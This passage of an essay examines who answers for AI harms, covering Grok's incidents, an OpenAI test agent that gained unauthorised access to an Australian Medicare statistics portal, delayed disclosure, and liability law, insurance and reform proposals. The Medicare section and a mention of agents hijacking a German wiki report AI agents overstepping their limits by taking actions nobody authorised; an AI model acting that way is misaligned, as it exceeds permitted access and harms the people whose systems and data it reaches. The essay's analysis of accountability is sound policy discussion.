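Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on his social network, X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. The update included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

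These explanations are better than "an error occurred". "Unauthorized modification" implies that someone made a change, so a regulator could ask who made it and why one person was able to. In its July statement, xAI identified the faulty instructions and said how long they had been in use. But it also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That distinction matters mostly to engineers, since xAI was responsible for both the model and the instructions.

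Around the end of 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or less clothing. One user asked Grok to write an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, and it wrote one beginning "I deeply regret an incident". Several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. Ars Technica pointed out that Grok had also written a defiant non-apology when another user asked for one.

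The apology was therefore evidence only of what the first user had asked for. A chatbot can't promise to change a product, compensate a child or appear before a committee. Headlines attributed the apology to the chatbot, but xAI itself had not apologized. It was answering journalists' questions with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

The altered photographs resulted from ordinary product decisions. The companies let people edit pictures of strangers without the strangers' consent and had Grok publish the results on X. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, and within a week it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Whether or not those limits worked well, X could have tried them before releasing the feature.

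Regulators knew which companies to approach. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general began one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Some people also sued over the images. The blocks took days, but investigations like these can take years.

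### The agent in the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an agent OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

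OpenAI said "our models took actions we did not intend", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office blamed "a rogue AI agent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the data had sat behind a fairly low fence and that "this AI agent scaled the fence".

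This personification is more defensible than "mutant algorithm" or "Grok apologised". Ofqual's formula carried out a policy, whereas this agent took steps nobody had told it to take. "OpenAI hacked Medicare" would be worse because it suggests the company planned the breach. The press also mostly named OpenAI. SBS News' headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) names both the agent and the company, and its *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) attributes the apology to the company rather than the models.

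But "did not intend" covers only what the agent did that morning. OpenAI's staff had chosen to run an internal model without the safeguards they apply to public products, as the company acknowledged in a statement reported in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). They found the breach only when they reviewed old test and training runs. Their security team had recorded it by 12 August. They told Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that date and 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

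The Australian government also performed poorly, as its agencies had failed to detect the breach. According to Information Age, nobody at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, after phoning Sam Altman. He called OpenAI's handling of the notification unacceptable and said it had taken "way too long". A few days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologised for both the breach and the company's response, and described the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited 29 days. The company said it intended to "take accountability" partly by helping Australia work out how AI developers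 should disclose such incidents, which is useful but doesn't make OpenAI answerable under the resulting rules.

OpenAI answered some questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, which Pearlman (2026) describes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Altman declined to attend, so the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in his place. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and he supported mandatory reporting. Four days before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed a breach at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). A representative of Anthropic, which had not had such a breach, told the same inquiry that his company would have reported one within days.

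The government also ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) lists Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, among the bodies taking part. The agencies carrying out the review were therefore partly examining their own conduct. The governor's commission on Buffalo Creek had the same problem, but it published its report. The Australian government has released only the 18 recommendations from its review, so nobody outside the government could check Marles's claim that the full report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections".

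Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports the government's 10 November announcement of a new regulator, which would be able to penalise AI companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and have not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor could then accept that nobody intended what the model did and still ask what the company had done beforehand. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which is a better metaphor than a tsunami or a rogue because it compares the AI to a gun, and a gun has an owner.

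On 1 October, VicNews published *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. OpenAI had apologised and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), promised money for Australia's cyber defences. Both steps were voluntary. The penalties in the government's plan would apply to future cases, not this one.

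### Did the words make a difference?

| Case | Description | Decisions behind the harm | Who investigated | Who bore consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | "Mutant algorithm" | Keeping grades in line with earlier years | MPs | Two senior officials lost their posts |
| Robodebt | "Robodebt" | Averaging incomes and removing checks | Courts and a royal commission | Taxpayers and some officials |
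| Grok | "Unauthorized modification"; Grok "apologised" | Releasing image editing with few limits | Regulators in several countries | X and xAI, through blocks and forced changes |
| Medicare portal | "Rogue AI agent" | Testing with fewer safeguards and reporting late | A parliamentary committee and government departments | OpenAI, mainly through damage to its reputation |

Blaming a machine did not prevent an investigation in any of these cases. Who investigated seems to have mattered more than what anyone called the failure. Holmes could compel ministers to testify, and she produced by far the most detailed account of who had decided what. The parliamentary committee in Sydney had to accept the executive OpenAI chose to send.

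However, all four cases are famous. If a company called a failure a glitch and everybody believed it, there would be no royal commission and the case would not be in the table. Researchers can only find out how often that happens by studying a larger set of failures, including little-known ones.

### Who responds when an AI system does harm?

The largest attempt so far is Richards and colleagues' study of the AI Incident Database. They downloaded its 962 incidents in March 2025 and sorted them by developer, deployer and victim. They then read the 638 news reports attached to the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response, and looked for patterns among similar incidents.

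Of the 163 reports the editors had tagged as responses, only five met their own definition, which requires a public, official response from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. The others mostly recorded what victims, campaigners and legislators had said, or what a company's spokesperson had told a journalist who asked. The five included a blog post Microsoft published after its chatbot Tay tweeted racist abuse in 2016, and Google's admission that its image generator was "missing the mark" when it drew racially diverse Nazis. Even in these five, the companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

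When journalists pressed them, companies often blamed somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running articles by invented authors, and said a supplier had assured it that humans had written the articles. After a system for detecting sepsis made many more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer said customers had been able to adjust it.

The finding that identifiable parties did not lead to more accountability is based largely on two comparisons. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with a response.

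Both findings are weaker than they look. A third of 48 incidents is 16, when about 22 would have been in proportion, and a gap of that size could be chance. The figure for unknown culprits is too high to be chance, but those responses came from people other than the anonymous forgers, such as parents and legislators in New Jersey after fake nude pictures of schoolgirls circulated there. They show that people demanded accountability, not that anyone was held to account. The study does establish that a known developer is not enough to ensure a proper response, since the database has hundreds of incidents with a known developer and only five proper responses.

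The study also suggests what helps, though the evidence comes from very few cases. When users suffered the harm, large technology companies gave substantial answers mainly when a regulator could apply an existing law. Organisations got better responses than individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay harmed users, but when it harmed an organisation in a later incident, it began a formal investigation within a month. The Medicare case fits this pattern, because few people who complain about an AI company get a telephone call with its chief executive. Where a business had deployed a large technology company's language model, Richards and colleagues found no response from the developer. The bank customer's case would be one of these.

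This evidence depends on what newspapers covered and what a handful of volunteers submitted, almost entirely in English, so the database can't show how often companies answer for AI failures in general.

### Does blame keep people quiet?

A serious objection to demanding culprits after every failure is that it might discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself and reported it, and the prime minister responded that an inquiry would consider criminal charges.

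Aviation has taken this problem seriously for decades. Under international rules, air accident investigations are meant only to prevent more accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for unintentional mistakes reported within ten days.

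Denmark offers evidence that immunity encourages reporting. Air traffic controllers there used to file about 15 reports a year. In 2001 a new law protected them from punishment for what they reported, and in the first year they filed more than 900, presumably because they were reporting a larger share of their mistakes. But the same law also made reporting compulsory and failure to report an offence, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

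An example with invented numbers shows why both parts matter. Suppose a company that reports a breach pays a fine of 10, and one that hides it has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and paying the same fine. Hiding the breach costs 3 on average, so the company hides it. If the law adds a penalty of 30 for concealment, hiding costs 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the company does better to report. Abolishing the fine for reported breaches would have the same effect. But if the chance of discovery falls to 10 per cent, hiding costs only 4 even with the penalty, so the law also depends on journalists, inspectors or employees who can discover hidden breaches.

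OpenAI's record suggests that the chance of discovery matters a good deal to whether a company discloses an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Fear of blame could explain the silence, but a company also has a reason to hide an incident when no law requires it to report one, and removing blame would not have changed that.

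Immunity in aviation is also limited. It protects pilots who make honest mistakes but not those who fly drunk, and it doesn't stop passengers' families from suing the airline.

### Blameless is not agentless

Software companies have borrowed the idea of a "blameless" review from aviation. When firms such as Google and Etsy review a service failure, they start by assuming the employees involved acted sensibly on what they knew at the time. They do this so that employees will describe what they did without fear of losing their jobs.

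A blameless account is nearly the opposite of agentless wording, though the two can sound alike. It describes decisions in detail and leaves out only the judgment of the people who made them. If the bank's chatbot gave bad advice after an update, the bank might say in a press release that an error occurred during maintenance. A good blameless review would state that the engineer on duty installed the update without running the mortgage test, because the test took four hours and her manager wanted the update live by three. The press release is useful only to the bank, but somebody could use the review to change the deadline or the test.

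Reviews of this kind work best when the company itself suffers from the failure, as an online shop does when its website goes down. When customers bear most of the harm, the company has less reason to investigate thoroughly. The bank's reviewers could easily stop at the four-hour test and never examine the role of the executives who closed the helpline. The review also protects the wrong party if the bank calls itself "blameless", since the bank doesn't need protection from its customers' questions the way an engineer may need it from her employer.

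### Two investigations of one crash

Learning and accountability can coexist if different people pursue them under different rules. On 22 August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, on the south coast of England, and killed 11 men. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch tried to learn why it crashed, while Sussex Police investigated whether the pilot had committed a crime. The police asked for the investigators' evidence, and in 2016 the High Court let them have film from cameras in the cockpit but not the pilot's statements to the investigators. Pilots might stop talking to investigators if the police could use what they said, whereas the film did not depend on anyone's cooperation.

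The investigators published their final report in 2017, with recommendations for making air shows safer. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter two years later. Because the investigation was separate from the prosecution, air shows could be improved before the verdict without dropping the case. The drawback of this separation is that a protected statement may contain what a bereaved family wants to know.

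The same division could apply to AI. Safety investigators and prosecutors could both use a developer's logs, test results and internal warnings, while only the safety investigators could use what employees told them in interviews. Employees who reported honest mistakes would not be punished, but their company would still have to explain itself and could be liable.

Australia's first attempt mixed the two purposes. The inquiry that would consider charges against OpenAI was also supposed to find out how security agencies had missed the breach, and officials depended on OpenAI's own technical briefing to understand what its agent had done. A careful lawyer might have advised OpenAI to say as little as possible at such a briefing. The November plan gives the jobs to different bodies, with the AI Safety Institute assessing models and a new regulator imposing penalties, but it doesn't yet specify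 what the institute could pass on to the regulator. The head of the Australian Computer Society, quoted by Information Age, asked about the people who would do the testing and investigating, "Where are those people in the plan?"

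## Can a company claim in law that an AI harm was an act of God?

In law, an act of God is harm from natural forces that no reasonable care could have anticipated or prevented. This defence would almost certainly fail for an AI system's own errors, because people built and deployed the system. Pittston called the Buffalo Creek flood an act of God but settled before a jury could rule on that claim. British courts have considered the defence in three well-known cases about water that escaped from human works.

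### Three floods

John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors carelessly failed to block some disused mine shafts on the site, according to the textbook chapter *The Rule in Rylands V Fletcher*. In December 1860 the water ran down the shafts and flooded the coal mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not known about the shafts, and nobody showed that he had been careless himself.

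In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held Rylands liable anyway. The judges approved a rule that anyone who collects on his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". This is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm he caused even if he did nothing wrong. Fridman writes in *The Rise and Fall of Rylands v. Fletcher* that judges at the time were adapting the law to an industrial society by moving away from the old idea that people act at their peril, so the decision went somewhat against the trend. The judges accepted that an act of God might be an excuse, but they didn't define the term because nobody claimed that an act of God had flooded Fletcher's mine.

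Mrs Marsland owned a chain of artificial lakes in Cheshire, which had done no damage for many years. On 18 June 1872, after extraordinary rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off several county bridges. The jury found that she had not been negligent and could not reasonably have anticipated such a flood, and in 1876 the Court of Appeal excused her. Lord Justice Mellish, quoted in e-lawresources' *Nichols v Marsland*, noted that the damage might have been prevented "if it had been anticipated". She escaped liability because the flood was unforeseeable, even though a stronger dam might have prevented the damage.

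The town corporation of Greenock, in Scotland, altered the channel of a stream to make a children's paddling pool. In 1912 very heavy rain made the pool overflow, and the water ran down a street into the town and damaged the Caledonian Railway's property. The natural channel would have carried the water away harmlessly. The corporation called the rain a *damnum fatale*, the Scottish equivalent of an act of God, but in 1917 the House of Lords held it liable. The judges said that anyone who replaces a natural channel must provide one that copes even with extraordinary rainfall. They also questioned whether the storm in Mrs Marsland's case should have counted as an act of God.

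The Greenock judges relied more on the duties of people who alter streams than on any progress in forecasting. But the defence covers fewer events as forecasting and engineering improve, because what someone could reasonably anticipate depends on what people know how to predict. If rainfall records show that a flood of a certain size has a 1 per cent chance in any year, the chance of at least one in a dam's first 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Mrs Marsland probably had no such figure, but an owner who has it can't call the flood unforeseeable, even if no one living has seen one.

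English judges have since narrowed the strict rule too, in two cases listed in Oxford University Press's teaching materials. Since *Cambridge Water* (1994), the type of damage has to be foreseeable, although the escape doesn't. *Transco* (2004) kept the rule but limited it to land and excluded physical injury, so an English victim of a chatbot could not use it. Its descendant in American law, which covers activities such as blasting, is more relevant to AI.

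### Could any AI failure qualify?

A defendant has to show that the cause was natural, that no human action contributed, and that reasonable care could not have prevented the harm. When the bank's chatbot gives bad mortgage advice, the bank can't show either of the first two, since a developer trained the model and the bank chose to use it for mortgages. The bank might do better on reasonable care if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, but that isn't enough. According to another summary of the Cheshire case, *Nichols v Marsland*, an act of God "is not, and never was, the same as inevitable accident". A proof that all language models sometimes hallucinate would at best show that the bad advice was an inevitable accident.

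The defence has a better chance when a natural event disturbs a computer from outside. In a Belgian election in 2003, an electronic voting system in Schaerbeek gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. Investigators found no fault in the software. Since 4,096 is 2¹², the likely explanation was that a single digit in the computer's memory had flipped from 0 to 1, which a particle from space can cause. If such an error affected an AI system that reads hospital scans, the cause would be natural. But engineers have known about these errors for decades, and manufacturers sell memory that corrects them. If a hospital had bought ordinary memory to save money, its defence would probably fail, as the corporation of Greenock's did.

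### Agreeing to call it a storm

People often confuse an act of God with a force majeure clause, which is a contract term that excuses a party from performing if certain events occur. The parties choose the events, which may include strikes, wars and new laws as well as floods. In English law, the clause's wording determines what it covers. Two companies can therefore agree to treat an event caused by people in the same way as a natural disaster.

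The developer of the bank's chatbot could therefore try to list "unexpected model behaviour" in its contract with the bank. If the bank signed, it might have no claim against the developer. But the customer didn't sign that contract, so the contract can't take away her claim against the bank. The bank could put a similar term in its own contract with customers, but courts in many countries can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers.

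Contracts can also move the cost in the other direction by making the bank reimburse the developer for any claims against it. A model law published by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void such terms for developers of the most advanced AI. It would also prohibit liability waivers and forced arbitration, in which customers give up the right to go to court.

### "The chatbot did it"

AI companies rarely plead an act of God. They more often argue that the system acted on its own, that the user misused it, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

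In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because it didn't give the discount after travel, as explained on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

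Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The words "a separate legal entity" are Rivers's, though people often attribute them to Air Canada. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another.

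The decision does not bind other courts, but the argument would probably fail elsewhere too. Even if a court treated the chatbot as a kind of employee, the airline would still lose, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work. Describing a chatbot as a person might mislead newspaper readers about who is responsible, but it gives a company little help in court unless the law also lets the chatbot own money.

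*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". It rejected Google's arguments that users could check the summaries for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The ruling weakens the position of any company that relies on a small notice under the chat window.

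### Misuse and surprise

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, says the alleged defects included default settings, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

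The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also cited his account of having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

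The argument about causation could succeed, because it is hard to show what someone in such distress would have done without a chatbot. The argument about misuse looks weaker, because it generally works only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a company that forbids minors to use its product without permission has evidently foreseen that some will.

On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a new judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a related lawsuit while the state courts dealt with theirs (Daily Journal, 2026). Swift reported in July that lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply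 as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to earlier claims against Meta.

The families' lawyers have a practical reason not to personify the chatbot. To win on product liability, they have to describe features that OpenAI chose. In their request to combine the cases, they criticise the chatbot's human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant availability and memory, which stored intimate details. If they wrote only that the chatbot had manipulated people, they would not have identified a defect, and OpenAI could reply that they were suing over speech.

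OpenAI's reply to another lawsuit comes closer to Mrs Marsland's defence. A woman says that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely it is described. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted this attack, but it was predictable that a few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be planning violence. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but they are also reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime, so OpenAI may still win.

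### Three ways to be liable

| | What the injured person must prove, besides the harm and its cause | What the company can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | It took reasonable care |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings | The product was as safe as people could expect, or no reasonable design was safer |
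| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care | The activity is common, or not that dangerous |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced negligence to a formula. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a consistency check on the bank's chatbot would prevent ten losses of $5,000 a year, or $50,000. The bank is negligent if it doesn't buy the check at $30,000, but not if the check costs $80,000, in which case the customers bear the $50,000.

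Under strict liability, the bank pays the $50,000 in both cases. It still wouldn't buy the $80,000 check, since paying the claims is cheaper. But it now has a reason to ask whether the chatbot is worth having, because the savings from closing the helpline must also cover the customers' losses.

In practice, many product liability claims about design resemble negligence claims. Under the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, a claimant would have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that looks up mortgage terms, or one that ends a conversation about suicide and connects the user to a person.

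The inevitability claim is risky for a developer under the test for abnormally dangerous activities. A developer that argues its most powerful models will sometimes cause serious physical harm, however careful it is, has conceded much of what an injured person would need to prove in an American court. It could still reply that AI is in common use. That is a good reply for a program that drafts emails, but a weaker one for training the most advanced models, which only a few companies do. The rule would not help the bank's customer, because it covers physical harm and she lost money.

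### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case for strict liability. His article *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

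Negligence is hard to prove because few outsiders can say which tests a careful developer would have run on a new kind of model, and the developer may be the only one who knows which tests it skipped. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove negligence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, strict liability also encourages developers to ask what would make their systems safe instead of which formal requirements they have to meet. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that liability gives companies a reason to test before release.

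The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. The Institute replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should remain worth building. That doesn't follow, because a developer doesn't receive all of the good. Suppose a system brings $100 million in benefits, does $20 million of harm and earns its developer $10 million before claims. Society gains $80 million, but the developer loses $10 million and withdraws the system. The developer could raise its price, since the people who benefit could pay more and still gain, but that won't work if the benefits go mostly to people who never pay for the product, as might happen with cheap medical research.

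The innovation objection would be fairer if it compared strict liability with the alternative, which also has drawbacks. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, likens today's advocates of AI liability to earlier generations of well-meaning legal reformers, but grants that they have a point. It asks whether users with little technical expertise should bear all the risk if firms let AI systems make larger and larger decisions.

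A deeper problem is that the worst harms are too large for anyone to pay for. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, the collapse of the legal system and an accident that kills a million people. A company worth $500 billion loses the same amount from a $500 billion judgment as from a $5 trillion one. According to an essay in Noema, once damages exceed what a company is worth, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

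Weil would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same flaw. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected cost of releasing the system without fixing the flaw rises by $100 million (0.1 × $1 billion).

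American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that state courts can change this. A bigger difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. If expert witnesses disagree tenfold about the 1 in 10,000 estimate, the award changes tenfold too. The scheme also fails if the first accident is the catastrophe.

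### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. They can't claim for purely financial losses, so the directive would not help the bank's customer.

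Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The company can try to rebut that presumption. It can't exclude its liability by contract.

The directive contains no act-of-God defence, but one of its defences resembles Mrs Marsland's. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone, not just the manufacturer, to discover the defect. The test covers the period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, which may last for years if the product is a regularly updated AI service. National legislatures can deny the defence in some circumstances.

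An English case from 2001, decided under the previous directive, suggests that a developer could not use this defence for hallucinations. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, and the suppliers argued that they could not have told which bags carried the virus. But they knew that some bags did, and the judge held that a known risk does not count as an undiscoverable defect, even when nobody can detect the virus in a particular bag. A developer similarly knows that some answers will be false without knowing which. The defence would better fit an entirely new kind of failure, such as a behaviour that no researcher had described or had the means to detect.

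The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for such rules. Recent incidents have raised the question of who is liable for harm an AI system causes during testing, before a company sells it. The revised directive may not cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, since OpenAI had not put it on the market.

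### American proposals

The Trump administration has preferred liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents establish whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does harm. Judges would have to decide that case by case, perhaps years after the models are obsolete.

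Several members of Congress want to settle the question by statute. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because a person whose records an agent steals usually has no agreement with the agent's developer.

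The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released in December, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this liability regime ambitious and describe the bill as the strongest of three before Congress. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it "did not intend", which would not be an excuse under a rule like this. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

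Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits in exchange for information about how their models work. Doctors and lawyers who use the models would remain liable to their clients. VentureBeat reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who tentatively supports the bill, pointed out a loophole that would let a company keep its specifications secret by accepting liability.

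An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophes, which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill that spring. Under this threshold, a merely negligent developer could be liable for seriously injuring 99 people but not 100. American law also limits liability for nuclear accidents, but it requires reactor operators to buy insurance and pay into a shared fund for victims, whereas the reports required by SB 3444 would not provide any compensation.

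California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to the California State Senate. It does not remove existing liability either, and it may help people who sue, since a report could show what the developer knew and when.

### Insurers and shared failures

Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the defendant can't pay, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

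Insurers worry more about many losses at once than about the average loss. Suppose 10,000 businesses use chatbots and each has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim each year, so the expected total is $100 million a year. If the chatbots fail independently, the insurer will receive between about 80 and 120 claims in most years and can set its premiums accordingly. If they all run on the same model and fail together after a bad update, the expected total is the same, but the insurer will receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the remaining year, which could bankrupt it.

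American home insurers generally exclude floods for much the same reason, since when one house in a valley floods, so do its neighbours. The federal government began to offer flood insurance in 1968 to fill the gap. With AI, the common cause is a company, which can test an update on a few customers before sending it to all of them. An insurer could require such testing as a condition of cover, as insurers have long required sprinklers in factories. An insurer that excludes AI altogether gives up that influence. Someone injured by a small firm's chatbot may then win in court and still not be paid.

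## What can vulnerability research add to AI governance?

A customer may lose her house before a court decides whether a company must pay for an AI system's mistake. Disaster researchers who study vulnerability start earlier and try to explain why the same event ruins one household and only inconveniences another. Regulators could use their methods to find decisions that no test of the software would reveal. But companies could also use the vocabulary of vulnerability to shift their own work onto the public.

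### The pressure and release model

Ben Wisner, one of the three researchers behind the 1976 *Nature* article, later wrote *At Risk* with Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon and Ian Davis. Their pressure and release model works like a nutcracker. A hazard presses on people from one side, their vulnerability presses from the other, and a disaster happens where the two meet. Vulnerability builds up in three stages:

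- Root causes are the long-standing ways in which a society distributes power, money and rights.
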